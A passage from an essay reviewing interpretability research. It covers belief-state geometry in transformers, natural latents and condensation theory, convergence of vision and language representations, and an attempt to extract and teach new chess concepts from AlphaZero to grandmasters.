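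Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the state, so b = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and sees a 0. The process may have been in A and moved to B, which has probability ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. Or it may have been in C and moved to A, which has probability ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. It can't have been in B, which only produces a 1. So bT⁽⁰⁾ = (⅙, ⅓, 0). The entries add up to ½, and dividing by that gives b′ = (⅓, ⅔, 0). If the next token is a 1, the process must have been in B and is now in C, so the belief becomes (0, 0, 1).

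| Tokens seen | Belief in A, B, C | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

These three beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the token after it. An observer who remembered only the next-token forecast would predict less accurately one step later. So training a network only to predict the next token still favors keeping track of the whole belief.

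Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Anyone who knows the tables T⁽ˣ⁾ can calculate every belief an observer could reach and plot the points without examining a network. For Mess3, another process with three states and three tokens, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each token moves the beliefs into a smaller part of the triangle, and the next token does the same to the result.

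Shai and colleagues predicted that this fractal would appear in the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, if they trained it on Mess3 sequences. After training, they fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the final layer to the correct beliefs. The plot closely resembled the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs they had not used to fit the map. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map could not have produced the pattern from arbitrary activations.

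A second process generates two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between their representations in the network, while the distances between next-token forecasts accounted for only 31%. But the researchers found this pattern only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

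The theory was specific enough that the experiment could have proved it wrong, which makes the result more impressive than finding a familiar property with a probe. But the theory was incomplete. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without storing the beliefs in a linear form. The task therefore doesn't determine how a network must represent its beliefs, and only the experiment could show that training leads to a linear form. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that parts of the architecture, such as attention, which lets the network draw on earlier tokens, change the ideal updates. So even a correct theory of the task leaves open Marr's questions about procedure and hardware.

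The example also falls short of what Green needs in one respect, because updating probabilities in the light of evidence is an old idea that the researchers already had. The researchers learned from the theory what to look for, which they would have been unlikely to guess, but they did not need it to supply every concept.

### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A theory of the task is especially useful when it leads to rival predictions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes so that each token encoded an output from all five. Nothing in the training data marked the tokens as combinations. An observer's knowledge of each process can be described by three numbers that add up to 1, so two are enough. A network could represent what is known about each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions,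 or it could track every combination, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

The trained networks were close to the smaller figure. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, whereas a network tracking every combination would have needed 135. Larger networks with ample room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When the researchers replaced some tokens at random, so that separate beliefs no longer contained all the useful information, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first. Some later added dimensions that improved their predictions.

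Sparse autoencoders could miss this structure because they assume only a few features are active at a time. An observer always has some belief about each process, so all five beliefs are present for every token. Researchers following the theory would therefore look for a few small shapes that are always in use. Shai and colleagues suggest that this constant use may explain why some autoencoder units are active on a large share of inputs.

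Processes can also influence each other, as two people do in conversation. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences from two simulated agents that each reacted to the other's last action. They could read a belief about each agent from a separate part of the activations. Replacing the belief about one agent with its value from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those it should make given the new belief. So the network used these beliefs, which the first experiments in 2024 had not tested. For some other processes, the replacement did not work well.

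Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of parallel sequences can be described as two agents reacting to each other. Being able to describe data this way is therefore no evidence that agents produced it, just as matching a rock's states to a program's is no evidence that the rock runs the program. The description becomes informative when it needs fewer dimensions and the network turns out to use that smaller number.

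### Shortcuts, ordinary text and unknown processes

A system can do a task well without solving it in the ideal way. For example, a network could predict a hidden Markov process from only the last few tokens. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut in six existing language models trained on ordinary data. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes and let them infer each pattern from its sequence.

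The models predicted well, but using only the most recent letters could have been enough for that. On four typical processes, Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. Still, a linear map could recover the correct beliefs from the activations of all six models. At the best layer, it accounted for 83–99% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the model and process.

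To see whether this came from a very short memory, Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. For most processes, beliefs were easier to recover from the activations when the model had read the real sequences than when it had read these simplified ones. But the simplified sequences still gave surprisingly high scores, so one-letter memory explains part of the apparent match. The experiments show that it cannot explain everything in the models' activations, but not that the models never use shortcuts.

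When they also replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new beliefs. Random beliefs did not have this effect. Since a belief determines the prediction for the next token, the replacement may have worked by changing only that prediction. Whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions is unresolved.

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the process themselves, but nobody can write down the process that generates English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead added one known variable to ordinary-looking text. This hidden variable slightly altered a language model's choice of words as the model wrote the text. It had eight values arranged in a ring and could move only to a neighbouring value. A smaller model then learned from the text.

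Only 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs about the variable was recoverable from the smaller model. Another model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, reached 41% on the same documents. So most of the score came from recognising the eight styles of wording, and only a small part from information about how the variable moved. The smaller model's arrangement of the eight values was better evidence that it had learned this movement. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted the model's activations best.

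With a real language model and real text, researchers do not know what the hidden states are. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of autoencoder units whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 candidates. If a shape represents a real belief, the position within it should predict the next token better than any single unit does. Five candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test. According to the paper's text, none of three randomly assembled groups passed, but according to a caption, one did.

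Only one of the five had some support from interventions. Pushing the model towards a corner of its triangle produced the expected kind of text with a score of 0.42, but one of the random groups reached 0.36. The three corners seemed to correspond to the grammatical first, second and third person, but the evaluating model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in ordinary text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Even if the interpretation is right, grammatical person is a concept people already had.

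The theory is much less informative when the process is unknown. It still applies in principle, because a hidden Markov process can represent any source of token sequences if it can have infinitely many states. But saying that the model has beliefs about the states of whatever produces English doesn't tell a researcher which states to look for. A complete belief about English would also need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it. The 2024 study left open which information it would keep.

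Researchers know exactly what task a language model was trained on, but "predict text" may not be a much better hint than "do hard things", because people write about almost everything. The approach works better on a narrower job that researchers can specify, such as keeping track of who is speaking. But they then have to guess that the model does this job, and their vocabulary limits what they can guess.

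### Solving the task without learning anything

Green could also complete the project without learning anything. Benson-Tilsen concedes that an automated search might find a program that performs the task. Even if that program contained a hash table, Green would then have two computers running a structure that nobody understands.

AI developers do much the same thing when they train a network. Their models predict text very well, but the developers have not learned from this which concepts the models use. The physicists learned something about prediction because they worked out for themselves what a good predictor has to remember.

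Benson-Tilsen's advice therefore depends on Green caring whether the ideas behind a program make sense, as well as whether the program runs, though the advice doesn't state this. This makes it slower to follow than it sounds, because an automated search will often produce a working program long before a person understands the problem. An investigator under pressure to deliver the program then has little reason to keep trying to understand the problem.

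### The example of physics

Vaintrob holds that physicists decoded an alien system mostly by improving rough models. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he adds that their starting point hardly mattered. One can begin with waves or particles, or learn quantum mechanics before or after relativity, and careful testing leads to the same theories. He also argues that an idea can be useful without being right, because makeshift ideas in physics often worked for reasons their inventors did not understand.

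He suggests a partial explanation. Physicists can often replace a detailed theory of small-scale events with a simpler one at a larger scale. Many different detailed theories lead to the same simple one, so an investigator can be wrong about the details and still find the right large-scale concepts. If neural networks have this property, patching rough models may be a much better plan for Green than Benson-Tilsen thinks. Vaintrob believes that interpretability is already further along than most people assume, and in some ways past the makeshift quantum theory.

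But physicists couldn't have started by doing the universe's task themselves, because it has no known task. Their success shows that refining models can work, but not that it is the faster method when the task is known. Vaintrob's example also includes some help from outside the data. Mathematicians had worked out how to multiply matrices in the nineteenth century, for their own purposes, before physicists needed the concept for quantum theory.

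The commenters' points about verification and compositionality apply to both approaches. One commenter argued that when claims are easy to check, starting assumptions are unimportant because evidence soon corrects all but the most dogmatic of them. The belief geometry experiments were easy to check because the researchers had written the processes and could calculate the correct beliefs. Levinson had no correct answer to compare with, and more data from Gemma would not have provided one, so the unlimited supply of activations is less useful than it seems.

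The commenter who brought up compositionality gave markets as another example of the problem. Someone can understand two markets well and still be surprised by what happens when they interact. The networks that kept separate beliefs about separate processes are a hopeful sign, because a researcher could study each belief by itself and then combine the results. But Ehrlich and colleagues found that the separation can break down when the observer receives only a summary of what the parts did, which is common in ordinary text. Suppose an observer learns that at least one of two people is at home. Any later news about one of them now changes what the observer should believe about the other, so two separate beliefs are no longer enough.

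## Using a general theory of which concepts are worth having

Green can arrive at the hash table by programming computers only if people and aliens who face similar problems develop similar ideas. Some researchers expect this because they think certain concepts are useful to almost any learner. With a theory of such concepts, an investigator might recognise one by its mathematical properties before anyone had named it, and without knowing what task the system performs.

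### Why different learners might share concepts

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant far away from it. For example, a driver a mile behind a lorry may need to know its speed, but not the position of every bolt in its engine. Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind converge on approximately the same ones.

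In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) cite how babies learn words as everyday evidence for this. Babies need only a handful of examples to learn a new word, so they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before hearing it.

Benson-Tilsen's J-tree, which humans invent without understanding the alien machine, would be a concept of this kind. But Benson-Tilsen assumes only that J-trees are natural "to some extent", and describes them as natural abstractions about computers. Someone who worked on everything except computers might never need one. So "useful to almost any learner" has to mean almost any learner in the same domain, and the explorer still has to know which domain that is.

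### Whether neural networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues observed that the representations of vision models and language models become more alike as the models get larger. They proposed that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Researchers cannot compare the activations of two such models number by number, because the lists have different lengths and their entries have no obvious counterparts. A common solution is to compare neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 1,024 images, each paired with a text. For each pair, the researchers find the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly to the image, and the ten other texts that the language model represents most similarly to the text. If three of the ten images are paired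 with texts among the ten, the score is 0.3. Random choices would give an average score of about 0.01.

They compare 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. For each pair, they keep the two layers that agree best. Picking the best of many scores can make models look similar by luck, so to correct for this, they shuffle the texts among the images 500 times and see how high the scores get by chance.

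Such corrections matter because a model's depth and width also affect how similar it seems to others. After adding suitable comparisons, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) still finds that more capable language models agree better with vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But language and vision models still agree far less than two models of the same type do. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence consists of such overall scores, which can hide disagreements about fine distinctions.

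In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become. This counts against the strong claim that scale alone will produce agreement, but it doesn't rule out partial agreement.

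The type of training may matter more than size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a result about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Two such networks, one trained on images and one on text, will learn the same representation up to a rotation if both types of data depict the same world and the training pairs connect the same states of it. Language models learn to predict the next token, which may be why they match vision models only partly. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations, matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

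Even strong agreement between networks could arise either because the world favours certain concepts or because people selected and described the data the networks learned from. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) points out that vision-only and language-only models train on separate collections of data. Shared examples therefore can't explain any agreement between them. But people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, so the two collections can reflect the same interests without sharing any items. Some of the 17 vision models had also learned from human labels, and others from captioned images. A better test would use data that people had little part in choosing, such as continuous recordings from sensors in places nobody visits.

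An investigator looking for a missing concept would need more than this type of agreement anyway. Two networks can represent the same images as similar without anyone knowing which concepts the networks use to tell images apart. Agreement up to a rotation also doesn't determine which directions are the units, so the problem of identifiability remains.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell try to define mathematically which concepts different observers should share. They start with two parts of the world, X1 and X2, and look for a latent variable, a quantity that an observer cannot see directly but uses to explain what they do see. A latent variable L is a natural latent for the two parts if

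I(X1; X2 | L) ≈ 0, H(L | X1) ≈ 0 and H(L | X2) ≈ 0.

Both quantities are in bits, where one bit is the information in one flip of a fair coin. I(X1; X2 | L) is how much someone who knows L can still learn about X2 from X1. H(L | X1) is how much more information someone who has seen X1 needs to determine L. So L has to account for nearly everything the two parts have in common, and an observer must nearly always be able to work out L from either part alone.

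Suppose X1 and X2 are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, which may be biased. Someone who sees mostly heads in one batch will expect mostly heads in the other, because both depend on the coin's bias, its probability p of landing heads. The obvious candidate for L is p itself. Once an observer knows p exactly, one batch reveals nothing about the other, so I(X1; X2 | L) = 0. But nobody can work out p exactly from 1,000 flips. The typical error is

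√(p(1 − p)/1000),

which for a nearly fair coin is √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

L is easier to infer from a single batch if it is the bias rounded to the nearest 10 points. A batch with 612 heads then almost certainly means that L is 60%, and only a result near a boundary, such as 548 heads, leaves real doubt. But rounding discards some of what the batches have in common, since coins with biases of 56% and 64% now have the same L. The table shows both errors, assuming that every bias is equally likely beforehand, in which case the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information.

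| Choice of L | Bits the batches still share, given L | Bits of doubt about L after one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 0 | unlimited |
| Bias to the nearest 5 points | about 0.3 | about 0.6 |
| Bias to the nearest 10 points | about 0.9 | about 0.3 |
| Whether the bias is above 50% | about 2.9 | about 0.04 |

A suitably rounded bias therefore nearly qualifies, but no rounding eliminates both errors. Larger batches allow finer rounding, and the errors become a smaller share of what the batches have in common.

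Temperature is a more familiar example. Once the gas in a container has settled, any two chunks of it have the same temperature. You can measure it from either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some calculation on X1 always gives the same result as some calculation on X2, and the two parts have nothing else in common.

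Suppose the row of buckets in Green's computer always begins at the same address, but the program chooses a new number of buckets each time it starts. Green records where the program stores two groups of a hundred articles. The places in either group are enough to determine the number of buckets, and once this number is known, the places in one group give no further information about the places in the other. The number of buckets is then a natural latent, and Green could in principle search for it without having the idea of a bucket.

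H(L | X1) ≈ 0 means only that some calculation can recover L from the recording. That calculation may be very hard to find, and finding it here would mean discovering the rule about remainders that Green was missing.

### Translating between two observers

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but may explain them with different concepts. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, anyone who knows the value of Bob's can calculate the value of Alice's. Bob's concept accounts for everything that X1 and X2 have in common. An observer can work out Alice's concept from either one, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's concept must contain the information in it. If Bob's concept is also a natural latent, anyone who knows the value of Alice's can calculate the value of Bob's too.

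Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use all of X1 as his concept, which is clumsy but accounts for everything X1 and X2 share. So Alice's concept has the guarantee only if Bob can calculate it from X1 alone and, by the same reasoning, from X2 alone.

The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone notes whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of doubt about the answer. By the theorem, knowing the coin's exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, and a more careful version of the argument halves this limit.

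The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts.
- Their predictions about those parts agree exactly. The theorem allows small errors in the conditions for a natural latent, but not in this agreement.
- Each observer's concept accounts for whatever the parts have in common.

These assumptions are reasonable for two scientists with rival theories that both work. Wentworth and Lorell also hope the theorem will help people and AI systems translate each other's concepts, though someone would still have to find out which parts of the world each concept is about. Green, unlike either scientist, can't predict the memory well and lacks an idea that would explain its regularities. The only concept Green has that satisfies the last assumption is the raw recording. Applied to the recording, the theorem implies only that the answer is somewhere in it,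 which Green already knew.

A search method may be more useful to Green. With a looser kind of natural latent, someone who has seen one part learns almost nothing more about L from the other. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching a dataset for three variables, any one of which accounts for everything the other two have in common. The investigator would then calculate what all three agree on and treat the result as a candidate concept. The method depends on a proof that if a latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind. In the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell withdrew their first proof because of a "fatal flaw", but a new version of the argument appeared in August 2026.

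### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat published a related theory, condensation, in 2025. It describes how a whole system of concepts can organise a body of data. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with every question it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of the visitor's questions, and the only quantity to minimise is the total amount of text fetched.

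Suppose the notebooks on fluid mechanics and on population growth both explain differential equations. A visitor who asks about both subjects gets the same explanation twice. Putting the explanation in a separate notebook, with labels for both subjects, avoids this repetition. In this theory, a concept is the content of such a notebook together with its labels.

Kirchner (2026) gives a small numerical example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Three words follow, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic takes one bit to record, and each word takes one more.

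With one notebook for each word, every notebook needs two bits because it has to record the topic too. Answering a question about the first two words then takes four bits, although the answer contains only three. If the topic has its own notebook, with labels for all three words, answering any question takes exactly as many bits as the answer contains. If someone forgets the label for the first word, that word's notebook has to record the topic again, and the question about the first two words takes four bits again.

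Eisenstat proved that if two people's notebooks both come close to the minimum cost for every combination of questions, they must contain approximately the same concepts under approximately the same labels. Strictly, the result applies to each concept taken together with all the broader ones above it.

| | Natural latents | Condensation |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory describes | One summary of what several parts share | Many concepts at different levels |
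| What the observers must agree on | The parts, and predictions about them | The questions, and how likely each set of answers is |
| What makes a concept good | It accounts for what the parts share, and either part reveals it | It helps keep the cost of every combination of questions low |
| Details that matter to only one part | Left out | Kept in a notebook with one label |

A natural latent is a simple case of condensation, with one notebook for whatever the parts share and one for the remaining details of each part. Condensation is better suited to systems with concepts at several levels, such as programs. But its result depends heavily on the assumption that visitors ask several questions at once. If they asked only one at a time, the best arrangement would be a separate notebook for each question, with no shared concepts. Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by the results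 it makes possible. He adds that the theory ignores the work the clerk does to calculate an answer from the notebooks, and that for some data no arrangement comes close to the theoretical optimum.

Even good arrangements may not match one to one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, describes a point that moves up or down at random. One person summarises its path by recording its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another records it at slightly different moments. Neither choice is better, and no entry in one list corresponds exactly to an entry in the other, but a few entries from one list nearly determine any entry in the other. Similarly, a human's concepts and an AI system's might correspond only in small groups.

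### Trying the theory on a language model

Eisenstat's theory gives a score for an arrangement of concepts but no method for finding a good arrangement. Kirchner therefore used the score to compare units from sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and random directions. Kirchner labelled each unit with the positions in a text that it carried information about. The score was the number of bits the units saved compared with storing every token separately.

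In artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the autoencoder's units got 86% of the way to the best possible score. When GPT-2 Small processed the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again did best, and its top unit responded to "once upon a time there was a".

The autoencoder scored lower than principal component analysis on lists of five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The shared concept was which of 50 words came first. The autoencoder split this concept into units for single words, such as "gym" and "pen", while principal component analysis found broader divisions that together carried more information. The score can therefore show when an autoencoder has split one concept into many.

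None of these units was an unfamiliar concept, and Kirchner did not test the theory's main claim, that two high-scoring arrangements agree. Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples, such as temperature and the bias of a coin, are also familiar. So no one has yet shown that either theory can find a concept in a real system that people didn't already have. Eisenstat himself wants examples that are "a bit less artificial". The field is also small, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers working on natural abstractions, according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

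Kirchner also tried random passages from the web, but no method saved a noticeable amount on them. Kirchner attributes this to how the test divides the text. The fourth word often has a regular role in a story's opening, but not in a random passage. Dividing the text into phrases or clauses might work better.

Both theories leave the choice of parts to the investigator, and Demski acknowledges that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Green would face the same choice with the computer's memory. If Green used fixed addresses as the parts, the comparison would fail whenever the program moved the whole table. Records would work much better, but Green would need the concept of a record to choose them.

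## Learning new concepts from the system itself

People might be able to learn a concept they lack from a system that already runs on it. Green can't learn this way from a memory chip, but a chess program can supply its best move in any number of positions, and a language model can answer questions about its own behaviour, though its answers aren't always true. Chess students often pick up an idea from well-chosen examples before they can put it into words, and researchers have tried to teach people concepts from AI systems in the same way. The researchers have to choose the examples without knowing what concept they illustrate, and then find out what the student learned.

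### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need neologisms, or new words, for the concepts machines use, because humans and machines divide up the world differently. They think some concepts belong only to humans and some only to machines, and they expect even those that seem shared to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would add a small M for "machine" to the word "sentiment", as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The autoencoder units that almost matched the first letter of a word are a good reason to do this.

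A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be needed, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. A full record of a network's arithmetic is too specific, like the word for the chairs. A remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is informative but too vague to predict much. Chess players have words in between, such as "fork", an attack on two pieces at once. The word applies to many games, and a player who learns it knows what to look for.

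Hewitt and colleagues add that the concept has to be within the learner's reach. They borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help.

One objection is that better models will come to share human concepts without any new words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems which surpass people are more likely to widen the gap, since people by definition don't know how to do what those systems do. The evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human concepts can be read accurately from the activations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such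 as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones. This fits the idea that the network departs from human concepts as it computes a move. But the lower accuracy shows only that familiar concepts have become harder to read, not that unfamiliar ones have replaced them.

Another objection is that people don't need new words because they can describe anything new by combining existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues grant that some description may exist for any concept, but point out that it would be tiresome to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". People can also build on a short word, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

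The reply shows that new words are convenient, but Green's difficulty was never a shortage of words, since anyone can explain a hash table to Green in ordinary ones. If Green named the moments when 12 and 20 land in the same chain "blicks", the name would make them easier to discuss but no easier to understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

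Other critics would rather have a complete map of a network's mechanisms, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped all the nerve connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still lack a meaningful understanding of it. The chip study, which also had a complete wiring diagram, supports this point.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find concepts in AlphaZero's neural network that people don't have, and then teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and it combines this with a search through possible continuations.

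They began with AlphaZero's own games and picked positions in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so it would be expected to score about 61% of the points against the other. The stronger version had learned to play these positions differently late in training, so what it had learned was unlikely to be elementary.

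For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero rates best and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept motivates the choice, for instance making one's pieces more active. They also assumed that the network represents it as a direction v in its activations. The concept should then be stronger along the chosen line than along an inferior one:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

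Here z⁺ₜ is the set of activations after move t of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the set after move t of the inferior line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among the directions that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours directions that involve few neurons. A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working version has to require a minimum difference between the two sides.

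Suppose there are only two neurons and the minimum difference is 1. After the first move, the activations are (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 0) in the inferior line, a difference of (2, 1). After the second move, they are (5, 2) and (1, 1), a difference of (4, 1). The direction (0, 1) gives a difference of 1 after each move, which meets the minimum, and its total size is 1. The direction (0.5, 0) gives differences of 1 and 2, which also meet the minimum, but its total size is only 0.5, so the method picks it.

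This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that small adjustments can't improve is also the best one overall. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this. But the best solution to the convex problem may not be a meaningful concept, because two lines of play differ in many ways. Schut and colleagues therefore added other inferior lines that leave the chosen line after its first move, its second and so on, since each comparison rules out more directions. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary. If a line was good because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

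They also had to choose which layers to search, so they fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games into the network and counted the independent directions in which each layer's activations varied. Layer 19 had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, and layer 23 had 6,771 and 6,544. They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. The positions themselves varied in about as many directions in both sets, 728 and 730, which is evidence against the difference coming merely from more varied positions.

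### Keeping only what is teachable and new

Many directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the directions that another network could learn something from.

For each candidate direction, the researchers searched for more positions where the direction satisfied the same inequalities between good and inferior lines, and used these positions as examples of the concept. The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero whose best move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the examples and tested it on the rest.

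Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so as a control, the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the cases they show, students trained on a concept's own examples learned its positions faster than the control students did. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students trained on the concept had reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also did better than the control students on random positions. They had evidently learned something more general from the examples as well, which matters for the experiment with people.

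The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest for not being new enough, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues found the main directions in which the activations vary during human games and during AlphaZero's games, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set. Suppose a concept is the direction (3, 4), the human games supply only the direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply only (0, 1). The closest match from the human games is (3, 0), with a squared error of 4² = 16. The closest match from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), with a squared error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is the difference, 16 − 9 = 7. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used.

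This is more objective than asking someone whether an idea seems new, but it compares the games played, not what the players understand, so a plan that grandmasters understand but seldom get the chance to play could pass as new. All the activations also come from AlphaZero's network, so any idea that humans have but the network doesn't represent would be missing from the human side of the comparison.

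### Teaching four grandmasters

The last stage tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. The four participants were grandmasters who held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. First, they chose a move in four positions for each concept. Next, they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero considered best. Finally, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the positions between the first and final sets, and never told the players which positions shared a concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

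| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

The results look less certain when broken down by concept. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three, and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But the standard error looks too small. With whole numbers of puzzles, eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11, it can't be less than about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead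 of the seven implied by the reported figures. A cruder test counts only the direction of each change. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say they would need a larger one to draw statistical conclusions.

The grandmaster study also lacked a comparison group, a problem that more participants would not solve. The student networks had one, but no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may teach a player to look for quiet, strange-looking moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level already look for such moves and are harder to influence. They may be right, but the student networks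 also gained something general from the examples, which makes the missing comparison more important.

### A concept or a set of examples

One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that one black pawn is a square further forward, but this weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nominally 9 points for 6, and still have the better game. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

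The other puzzle illustrates the same concept. AlphaZero made a modest queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice near White's own king several moves later, although players normally avoid opening lines there.

Schut and colleagues describe both as quiet moves that improve a piece's position and prepare an unusual long-term sacrifice. They add that this description may not fully capture the concept, and that what the examples have in common may not be clear. They also measured how the new concept relates to known ones, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four positions correct before studying it and two of four afterward, and called the idea in one line of play useful but "not natural".

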